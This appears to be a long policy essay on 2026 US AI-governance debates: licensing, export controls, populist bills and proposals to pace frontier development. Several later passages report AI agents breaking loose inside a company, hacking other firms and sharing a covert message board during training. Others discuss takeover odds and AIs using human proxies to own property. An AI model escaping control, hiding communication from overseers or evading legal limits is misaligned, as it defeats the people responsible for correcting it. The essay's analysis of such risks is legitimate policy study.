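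Pethokoukis worries more about fear of AI than about AI itself. In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, published in October, Pethokoukis (2026) blamed two decades of slow growth for the rise of populism. He thinks advanced AI could speed up economic growth even if it never surpasses human intelligence, so his case for leaving it alone does not depend on AGI arriving.

His AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell puts more trust in the companies. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argues that AI leaders should look for solutions among themselves rather than pass the problem to politicians. She cites OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a company holding back. But in *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) does not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down unless the government leads. He also doubts that it will, because of political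 polarisation, competition with China and the government's poor record on social media.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, disputes the danger of AGI more than predictions of when it will arrive. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Reason, 2026), he reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He treats the book's programme as an extreme proposal to outlaw promising research. Ball also doubts that AI will end humanity, so on this point he is closer to Chilson than Hammond is.

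The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most direct argument about abuse of political power. Its *Misalignment by design* says that people worry too much about powerful AI and too little about political power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, also a free-market group, has spent much of 2026 objecting to particular uses of that power.

None of these arguments depends on AGI being far away. The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly comes from outside the right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

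### How fast society adapts

Free-market writers often rely on history. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that technology has improved lives in the past and that this record is a useful guide now. The R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* (2026) places fears of an AI "job apocalypse" among earlier anxieties about new technology.

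Hammond also cites a historical example, the wars that followed the printing press. Ball points out that early farmers were probably less healthy than hunter-gatherers. Schlott could be right about the long run without refuting either of them, because a technology can make people richer over a century and still ruin many in its first twenty years.

Pethokoukis himself supplies some evidence for this. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he recalls asking David Autor, an economist who studied the American jobs lost to Chinese imports, whether the United States should have opened to trade with China at all. Autor's only suggestion was that a slower opening might have given workers more time to adjust. Trade with China made many goods cheaper, but imports arrived faster than some of the workers who lost their jobs could find new ones.

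The evidence so far favors the free-market writers in the argument about institutions. Courts are receiving far more cases from people without lawyers but are still deciding them about as quickly as before. Hammond could still be right, because he does not expect courts to break down until 2032 at the earliest.

### Whether a weak state endangers liberty

CEI describes how government could come to control society through AI by funding data centres, setting technical standards, buying AI systems and deciding who shares in the profits. Much of this would happen without formal regulation. CEI uses the term "regulatory dark matter" for grants, guidance, procurement terms and partnerships that direct an industry but are left out of the usual counts of new rules.

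The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic fits this description well. It used procurement powers, not AI regulation, to try to cut the company off from its customers. CEI's argument also applies to much of what the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) wants, because a company that depends on a grant has good reason to please the people who award it. This includes the federal money for data centres that Daniel King proposes and the industrial strategy for robots.

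CEI would deregulate both AI and the networks it depends on. It wants private owners to build power lines, roads and communications networks, with fewer exclusive franchises and with new property rights to suit them. Hammond would probably welcome faster permits for power lines, but he would disagree about public services. He doubts that cutting an agency ends the demand for its work, and he thinks a very weak state endangers liberty too.

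CEI's plan also needs a working state, because it relies on property rights, liability and ordinary law, which people enforce in court. If AI fills the courts with cases, a company whose neighbour has cut its power line may wait years for a judgment. CEI could answer that the government should run good courts and do little else. That would narrow its dispute with Hammond to which other public services the government should improve, although CEI would still fear what a more efficient tax office or welfare agency might do.

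### Whether light rules grow into licences

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, thinks a small reporting requirement can grow into stricter regulation. He warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that China began with light registration of AI systems and ended up with licensing. China's experience is weak evidence of what American courts would allow, but events in Washington soon gave his worry more support.

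In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that included a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Within about two weeks, the administration made Anthropic withdraw public access to its new model, Fable, because of security fears. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result licensing in all but name and complained that nobody, including the officials who granted approval, knew what a company had to do to get it.

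Thierer feared that officials would use such powers against companies they disliked. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Critics on the left made a similar complaint about the secret terms the administration settled in August. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes those terms as voluntary in name only. Newer versions of Fable were on sale by December, so the system has mostly delayed models rather than banned them.

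These events are strong evidence that officials can make a voluntary programme compulsory. They are weaker evidence against transparency duties, because the government stopped Fable with powers it already had. California's SB 53 still gives no official the power to block a release, though its duties could grow. Illinois has already gone from disclosure to annual audits, and requiring a company to pass an audit before each release would amount to licensing.

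In reply, Ball proposes defining the state's role early and narrowly, so that officials have less room to improvise. The June events support his argument, since the administration acted without any statute on frontier models. But a narrow statute would not have stopped Hegseth from using a procurement law against Anthropic, so Congress would also have to limit the powers that older laws give officials.

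*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. This would spare a small company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model. But a hostile administration could punish a company more easily if the rules covered only a handful of companies instead of thousands. Ball's private verifiers could make such punishment harder to justify if they published evidence that the company had kept its promises.

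Free-market writers would prefer to rely on existing laws. In R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), Thierer and two other critics of regulation discuss whether liability could deal with AI's harms without giving officials control over releases. Liability could probably deal with a bad medical chatbot, because an injured patient can sue a company that has money to pay. It would do far less for the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupted the company, which is one reason Ball wants other rules for such risks.

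### Export controls on models and chips

The government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Chilson and Thierer argue that unexplained use of these controls will make companies delay new models and thereby deprive the public of useful tools. They dislike Anthropic's support for regulation but think its treatment was bad for every AI company.

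On this point, FAI's June commentary and the R Street writers largely agree. The right disagrees more about chips. Hammond wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, while David Sacks wanted to sell China older chips. CEI is wary of copying a rival's industrial policy, and would let other governments waste money on favoured companies while America removed obstacles for its own. That is an argument against subsidies, and it doesn't settle whether to sell China the best chips.

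The Fable episode creates a problem for Hammond, who wants the government to use export law more forcefully, because officials used that law to keep an American model from Americans. He could reasonably reply that everyone can know in advance which chips need a licence, while nobody knew what would make Fable acceptable. Congress could write that distinction into law by letting officials restrict chips and machinery but requiring a court's approval before they withdraw a model from the domestic market.

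### The AI results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems made new mathematical discoveries and found security flaws that people had missed for decades. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI progress had stalled. Pethokoukis had already accepted that progress was fast, and the arguments of CEI and Thierer depend little on its speed.

The results are also consistent with the claim that society changes slowly. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told Pethokoukis in July that the best models were improving extremely fast but that companies would take much longer to reorganise around them. Programmers already get a lot of help from AI, and lawyers and call centres are beginning to, but closing whole departments is harder. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, but a hospital that wants to replace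 its billing office still has to change its contracts, retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers.

Pethokoukis noted in August that the expected date of AGI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Kalshi kept moving later, even as companies announced rapid progress. He wondered whether forecasters were expecting a deliberate slowdown. They may also be using strict definitions of AGI, since a system can do superb mathematics and still fail a test that requires physical work. Either way, the later dates do not show that current models are weak.

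Better models make both careless releases and mistaken government delays more harmful, so AI progress alone does not settle whether government helps. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, releasing it carelessly does more harm, but so does an official's decision to block it for a year if it could have helped the hospital find and fix the flaws first. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* recommends avoiding confident predictions of doom or paradise and governing in small steps. Ball would accept much of that, but small steps work only if people have time to learn from each one.

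### The populist right

Many populist conservatives accept that AI is dangerous and want the government to restrain the companies that build it. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee have led this effort among Senate Republicans. In 2025 Blackburn led the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.

Child safety is their easiest cause to explain to voters. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. R Street Institute's *Beyond the Screen* (2026) says the bill would ban anyone under 18 from using personalised AI chatbots. It also says a second bill, the CHATBOT Act, might force companies to check users' ages intrusively. R Street objects that a ban would widen gaps in achievement and opportunity between children. A child whose parents can afford a tutor would lose less than one who had only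 the chatbot.

Enforcement would also affect adults, because a service with 100 million users, a tenth of them under 18, would have to check the other 90 million to find the minors. Ball thinks state bans on chatbot therapy mainly protect therapists, but that objection is weaker for rules about minors, since even people who want adults to choose for themselves usually make exceptions for children. A narrower law could require safeguards against sexual content and encouragement of suicide without restricting a chatbot that tutors mathematics.

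Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter. This is a transparency requirement, and Ball himself wants verifiers to report on how automated AI research affects employment. He would object if Congress used the reports to reserve jobs for people. The reports might miss the main effect, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

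The sharpest disagreement with FAI is over frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused $1 million a day. Ball opposes giving officials this kind of control before there are good standards to apply. Hammond's 2023 position is less consistent with FAI's current one, because he wanted the riskiest research to happen only in government data centres.

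Blackburn combined many populist demands in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from around the time the White House proposed its own framework in March 2026. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Thierer objecting to the draft's many new mandates and to liability rules that could bring a wave of lawsuits. Free-market writers can support ordinary liability and still dislike a law that creates new reasons to sue. But their objection shows that "let the courts handle it" is an incomplete policy unless it specifies what people can sue for.

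Some populists reject the goal of human-level AI. Pethokoukis cites a 2023 essay in Compact by Michael Cuenco, who wanted everyone who would lose from AI to unite against those who would profit, and policymakers to make preventing human-level AI an explicit aim. Hammond has some sympathy with that aim, since he has argued that nobody has to build a single superintelligence. But he wants AI to transform government and most industries, which Cuenco's alliance would aim to stop. Pethokoukis treats the populists' aversion to risk as common to the left and the right. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he calls demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence inevitable.

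The strictest AI bill of 2026 came from the left. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a new cabinet department for AI and prison terms of up to 20 years. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill conflicts with Sanders's earlier plan to pay for public programmes from AI profits, because restricting the companies would shrink those profits. Republicans who want AI companies to slow down and also pay displaced workers would face the same conflict.

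Polls suggest that the populists have an audience. Pethokoukis cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These near-equal figures suggest that a Republican who campaigns against AI companies would have an audience in both parties. Neither poll measured support for a particular bill, however. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity and still oppose government tests.

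Populists and Hammond agree most about China. Heritage Action and American Compass joined his August 2026 call for stricter chip controls, and neither group shares the common free-market view that an export ban is an exception that needs special justification.

| Question | Free-market writers | Ball and Hammond | Populist conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AGI near? | Possibly, says Pethokoukis; others rarely rely on the date | Yes | Many take it seriously, and some reject the goal |
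| How fast will institutions change? | Gradually, with public resistance slowing AI down | Fast, with courts and agencies at risk in the 2030s | Too fast for workers and families |
| Does a weak state endanger liberty? | CEI fears political power more | Hammond fears a weak state about as much as a strong one; Ball fears a strong one more | They worry more about powerful companies |
| What rules should frontier developers face? | Mostly existing law and liability; some at AEI accept disclosure | Disclosure and independent checks, with stricter oversight for Hammond | Government tests before release |
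| Are export controls legitimate? | Disputed for chips; Chilson and Thierer opposed their use on Fable | Yes for chipmaking machines; Hammond also backs them for chips | Yes, and stricter ones for chips |

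## Disagreement with AI safety advocates over slowing development

Hammond often agrees with AI safety advocates about what governments should do next. In 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Hammond's "Ninety-five Theses", accepting 71, rejecting 23 and leaving one undecided. Excluding theses that were close to plain facts or claimed only that something "may" happen, he put his agreement at about 60 per cent. By September 2026 the two sides had moved closer, because Hammond and Ball had both said they wanted some way to slow AI down.

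### What Mowshowitz accepted and rejected

Mowshowitz is sceptical of most regulation, but he called the case for overseeing frontier developers overwhelming. He liked thresholds based on computing power because misclassifying a model this way does little harm. A company that wastes a huge amount of computing power on a weak model only has to run some unnecessary tests. Officials enforcing a law on how AI is used would have to check what everyone does with it, which he thought would end in universal surveillance. He even accepted Hammond's use of the Defense Production Act, since he expected nothing better from Congress.

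Hammond argued that safety tests cost little compared with a $100 million training run. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought developers had more reason to worry about failing a test than about paying for it. He wanted the government to be able to intervene as well as monitor, because somebody has to decide whether a company may continue after its model fails.

The two disagreed more about how much control people will have. Hammond thinks nobody has to build a superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted that the few leading companies could still choose not to, but doubted this would last as the pressure on them grew. Hammond also called speeding AI up or slowing it down a false choice. Mowshowitz agreed that the path matters more than the pace, but pointed out that going slowly gives people time to learn which paths exist.

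Mowshowitz also had less faith in Congress than Hammond did. Hammond wanted it to legislate as fast as it did under Roosevelt, while Mowshowitz hoped only that it would get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react to events. He rejected Hammond's more hopeful view of jobs because he thought AI could take both a person's job and the job that would have replaced it.

### From the employees' letter to the Super Intelligence Force

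In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, including Ball's, with 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

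In August, President Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

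In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

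The Trump administration mostly resisted. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, Reuters reported, but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulator. That charge applies better to the outside tests than to the waiting period, because tests cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, while the wait would most restrict whoever had the strongest model.

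The table shows what Hammond, FAI and Ball said about each step.

| Step in 2026 | Hammond and FAI | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Hammond argued for pacing in August | Signed it |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September | No statement found | No direct reply found |
| US-China channel for AI incidents, September | FAI's newsletter welcomed it in October | No statement found |
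| Super Intelligence Force, October | No statement found | No statement found |
| Amodei's proposals, November | No statement found | No statement found |

The government began saying "super intelligence" after Trump complained on social media that he disliked the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In early November Hammond gave FAI's programme the same name and urged this and future administrations to keep the term for frontier systems. Although this was an obvious occasion to comment on the task force, he did not mention it or Amodei.

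Ball's statements need more careful reading because he works for OpenAI. The AI Daily Brief summarises the company's position as being that progress may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. Ball signed the letter as an individual, though under his OpenAI job title. In August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched his team's blog on OpenAI's website with a notice that the views were his own. He again separated his personal views from his role in an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. As an OpenAI executive, he said only that elected leaders should decide policy towards China and that the company should tell them candidly what it sees. As a private citizen, he said an arms race "benefits nobody" and that he had never liked *Winning the Race*, the title of the AI Action Plan he helped write.

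### Hammond's plan for coordinated delays

Hammond made his case in an August post, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thought several American companies were about to automate all AI research, from preparing data to designing new models. So far, the time people needed to build each model had also given everyone else time to test the last one and repair their defences. Hammond expected that interval to shrink. A jump as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 had taken three to six months, and he predicted one at least every day. He also noted that no law explicitly stopped a company from letting such a process run indefinitely and releasing the result.

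He argued that the companies know this, but each fears that its rivals will carry on if it stops. His remedy relies on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The leading developers would form a consortium to share safety practices, report incidents, set standards and pay for independent verification. It would also enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

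If the consortium required 30 days between large jumps, companies could make about 12 a year instead of the 365 in Hammond's forecast. That would be a drastic slowdown from his forecast, but still three to six times as fast as the two to four jumps a year he described for the recent past. Ball similarly wrote that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate".

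The forecast may be too high. Hammond drew a straight line through past release dates, which implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. In early December, public releases were far below that rate. But he suspected that new models would be private by default by then, so the public release rate can't show whether he was right.

A delay that applies before anyone has shown a particular model to be harmful is a precaution, whoever imposes it. Hammond can still say that it differs from the comprehensive statutes he opposes, because a consortium could revise its rules within days of a change in the technology. Ball's argument from ignorance is harder for him to answer, because the members would still know less about the next model than about the last one when they decided which jumps were large enough to trigger a delay and how long it should last.

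A coordinated pause does raise an antitrust problem. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is small, because violating the main antitrust law requires an agreement. The risk grows as the commitment becomes firmer, but solving Hammond's problem takes a firm commitment. Section 708 would help, though only if the administration approved the agreement, and Sacks's comments suggest it might not. The consortium could also become a cartel. If the five largest developers can delay a sixth company's model, an outside body needs to check that they are acting for safety.

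### A pause now or the option to slow down later

Drayson does not report what Dillingham said against a pause at the Chicago debate, and Dillingham's case seems to be unpublished. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a case against a pause for readers who care mainly about catastrophe. He argues that the pauses most likely to happen would set safety back badly, that the idea of a pause has less lasting political support than it seems to have, and that it makes the politics of AI worse. His argument depends on which pause a government would adopt, so it is stronger against a hasty ban than against a planned and tested delay.

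Many safety advocates do not want an immediate pause either. But Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded one, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks no laboratory should be doing capabilities research now, even if its rivals continue. Mowshowitz disagreed with Irving in August, though he was much less confident in that view than he had been two weeks earlier. He reviewed ways to pace AI and preferred making developers present a safety case, an argument from evidence that the next step is safe. He also liked reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work.

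Ball suggested to Berruezo that developers might slow the growth of AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while they worked hard on making models easier to monitor. The delay would help only if they did that work. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on alignment and control for self-improving AI. With 20 people, a year's delay would produce about 20 person-years of work. Moving 200 researchers to the problem would produce as much in just over a month.

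### Misalignment and the nature of superintelligence

Ball wrote in August that with "even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz thinks Ball is this optimistic because he expects superintelligence to be less powerful than safety advocates do. Mowshowitz agrees that modest care would put people in a strong position if Ball is right about that, but thinks a good outcome would otherwise take an extraordinary effort.

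Some people inside the industry give much worse odds than Ball. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, but warned that his numbers change from day to day. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He was speaking for himself, and also thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of controlling one. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

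Ball argued in the spring that an AI attempting a takeover would fail partly because it would need capital, but he has since weakened that argument. According to Axios, he later wrote a personal essay describing "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. He also told Berruezo that AIs acting independently in the economy were "probably inevitable". He wants laws against AIs owning property, but a dishonest AI could get around them by paying a person to own things on its behalf.

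Ball should change his mind if an AI agent raises money, obtains closely guarded secrets and deceives its overseers in a single effort without human help, because he expects no AI to do all three together. Safety advocates should worry less if auditors with full access to several generations of models reliably find the bad goals that researchers planted and find no others.

### How late the warnings come

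Waiting for clearer evidence, as Ball prefers, works only if the evidence arrives before the disaster. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI began losing control of its agents in May 2026, when they started breaking loose inside the company. The agents quickly reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and worse details came out in August. Mowshowitz writes that models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that OpenAI found this out only after the attack on Hugging Face.

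The evidence partly supports both sides. A warning came before a catastrophe, and OpenAI paused some of its training. But about two months passed between the first breakouts and the hacking that exposed them. Two months was less than one model generation when a major new model took three to six months, whereas it would span about 60 large jumps at the rate of one a day that Hammond forecasts.

Monitoring AI models may also get harder. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which people can read. Ball compared them to children, who write down 3 + 4 when they first learn to add and later do it in their heads. As models do more without writing it down, he said, the whole industry finds it harder to guarantee what a new model will do. He thinks researchers can solve this with deliberate effort.

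The time between an AI's first misbehaviour and its discovery would be a good measure of whether Ball or the safety advocates are right. Safety advocates have less reason to demand a slowdown if that time shrinks from one incident to the next and developers find the problems before victims do, while Ball has less reason to wait if it grows. The reporting deadline in California's SB 53 starts on the day of discovery, so officials who want to use this measure would also have to ask when the misbehaviour began.

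### Checking that everyone has slowed down

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that countries halt dangerous advances while people keep access to existing AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to wait until it can proceed safely. Such an agreement would achieve little unless outsiders could tell whether countries were complying. Outsiders can see a large data centre and measure its electricity use, but they cannot see a better algorithm.

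Rules that cover only released models would not solve this, because they could slow public access without slowing development. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned, in a comment with his signature on the letter, that such rules could push the strongest capabilities into private systems that only a few people can use.

Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing a secret training run. They would catch a 26-week run about 94 per cent of the time, but a four-week run only about 34 per cent. If automated research makes training faster, an agreement that inspectors can enforce today may become unenforceable within a few years. Safety advocates could take this as a reason to reach an agreement quickly, and their opponents as a reason not to rely on agreements at all.

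Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States now build technology to verify possible agreements. RAND also wants emergency plans, similar in spirit to "Radical Optionality". Dawn Song, an AI researcher at Meta who signed the letter, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and thought the world might never need it, but argued that nobody could safely invent it during a crisis.

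Governments could test verification before depending on it by having a company try to hide a training run in its own data centres while inspectors look for it. Ball's fear that controls on computing power would require massive surveillance would be less convincing if the inspectors usually found the run without reading customers' data. If they usually failed, advocates of a treaty would have to explain how it could work.

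### Whether China would slow down too

In August, Hammond said the China problem could wait until American companies had learned to coordinate. The foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands treats it as more urgent in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He argues that if the United States is thinking about pausing or pacing AI, it also needs to get serious about making China show the same restraint.

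Brands published this at a conservative think tank. Howell, who is at the same think tank, wants AI companies to find their own solutions. The centre-left Center for American Progress wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to issue a joint statement, because controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money. Brands is closer to that position than to Sacks's, so being on the left or the right does not by itself determine a person's view of a slowdown.

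Trump and Xi met in late September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which the press compared to the nuclear hotline. On 21 October, FAI's newsletter Policy Gradients endorsed the channel in *The U.S.-China Hotline for Super Intelligence Is a Great Step Forward*. The two governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

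The American announcement mentions "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews. If officials read these terms literally, China might report a fraud that used an ordinary chatbot, while the United States might report only failures of its strongest models. A hotline does not slow development, but it could show whether either government will admit an embarrassing failure to the other, which any larger agreement would require.

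If China promptly reported a serious incident that American agencies had not yet detected, people who assume it would cheat on a reciprocal slowdown should reconsider. If it stayed silent about an incident that later became public, advocates of such a slowdown should expect less cooperation from it. The same test applies to the United States, since Chinese officials will watch whether they learn of American companies' failures through the hotline or from newspapers.

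Christiano thinks the Chinese threat is itself a reason to slow down, and that American laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the Americans could no longer risk stopping even if they saw their own models going wrong. FAI's writers also worry about Chinese copying and theft, but they have mostly proposed sanctions and export controls in response. Better security would help under either plan, because a country gains little by staying ahead if its rival can steal the result.

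### The danger of state control

Ball regards concentrated power as the largest long-run risk from AI. He told Berruezo that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab" over a technology that people need for free expression. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that he had warned in June against putting oversight inside intelligence agencies, which might then restrict who could use frontier models. Four months after that warning, Trump put the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence.

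Hammond is less alarmed by central authority. In his August post, he argued that liberalism began when people jointly deferred to a higher power to keep from killing one another. Mowshowitz adds that the liberal order will not survive if AI outperforms people at nearly everything and nobody can steer it. On that view, keeping the state weak would protect freedom only if something else kept AI under human control.

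Ball concedes part of this. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, he wrote that decentralisation does not solve every problem, and that a few serious risks require collective action, which should be as "narrow and modest as possible". According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, he has also pointed out that he never criticised SB 1047's kill-switch requirement. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed the letter with a similar worry. He thinks many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI, and that a mechanism invented during a crisis is sure to be bad.

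Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training would test this worry. If officials used the power under published criteria, treated a critic such as Anthropic the same as a favoured supplier, and lifted each delay once the developer met the conditions, Ball would have less to fear from it. If they delayed a critic's model but not a supplier's equally dangerous one, safety advocates should want courts or an independent body to make the decision. The unexplained withdrawal of Fable in June already supports Ball's concern.
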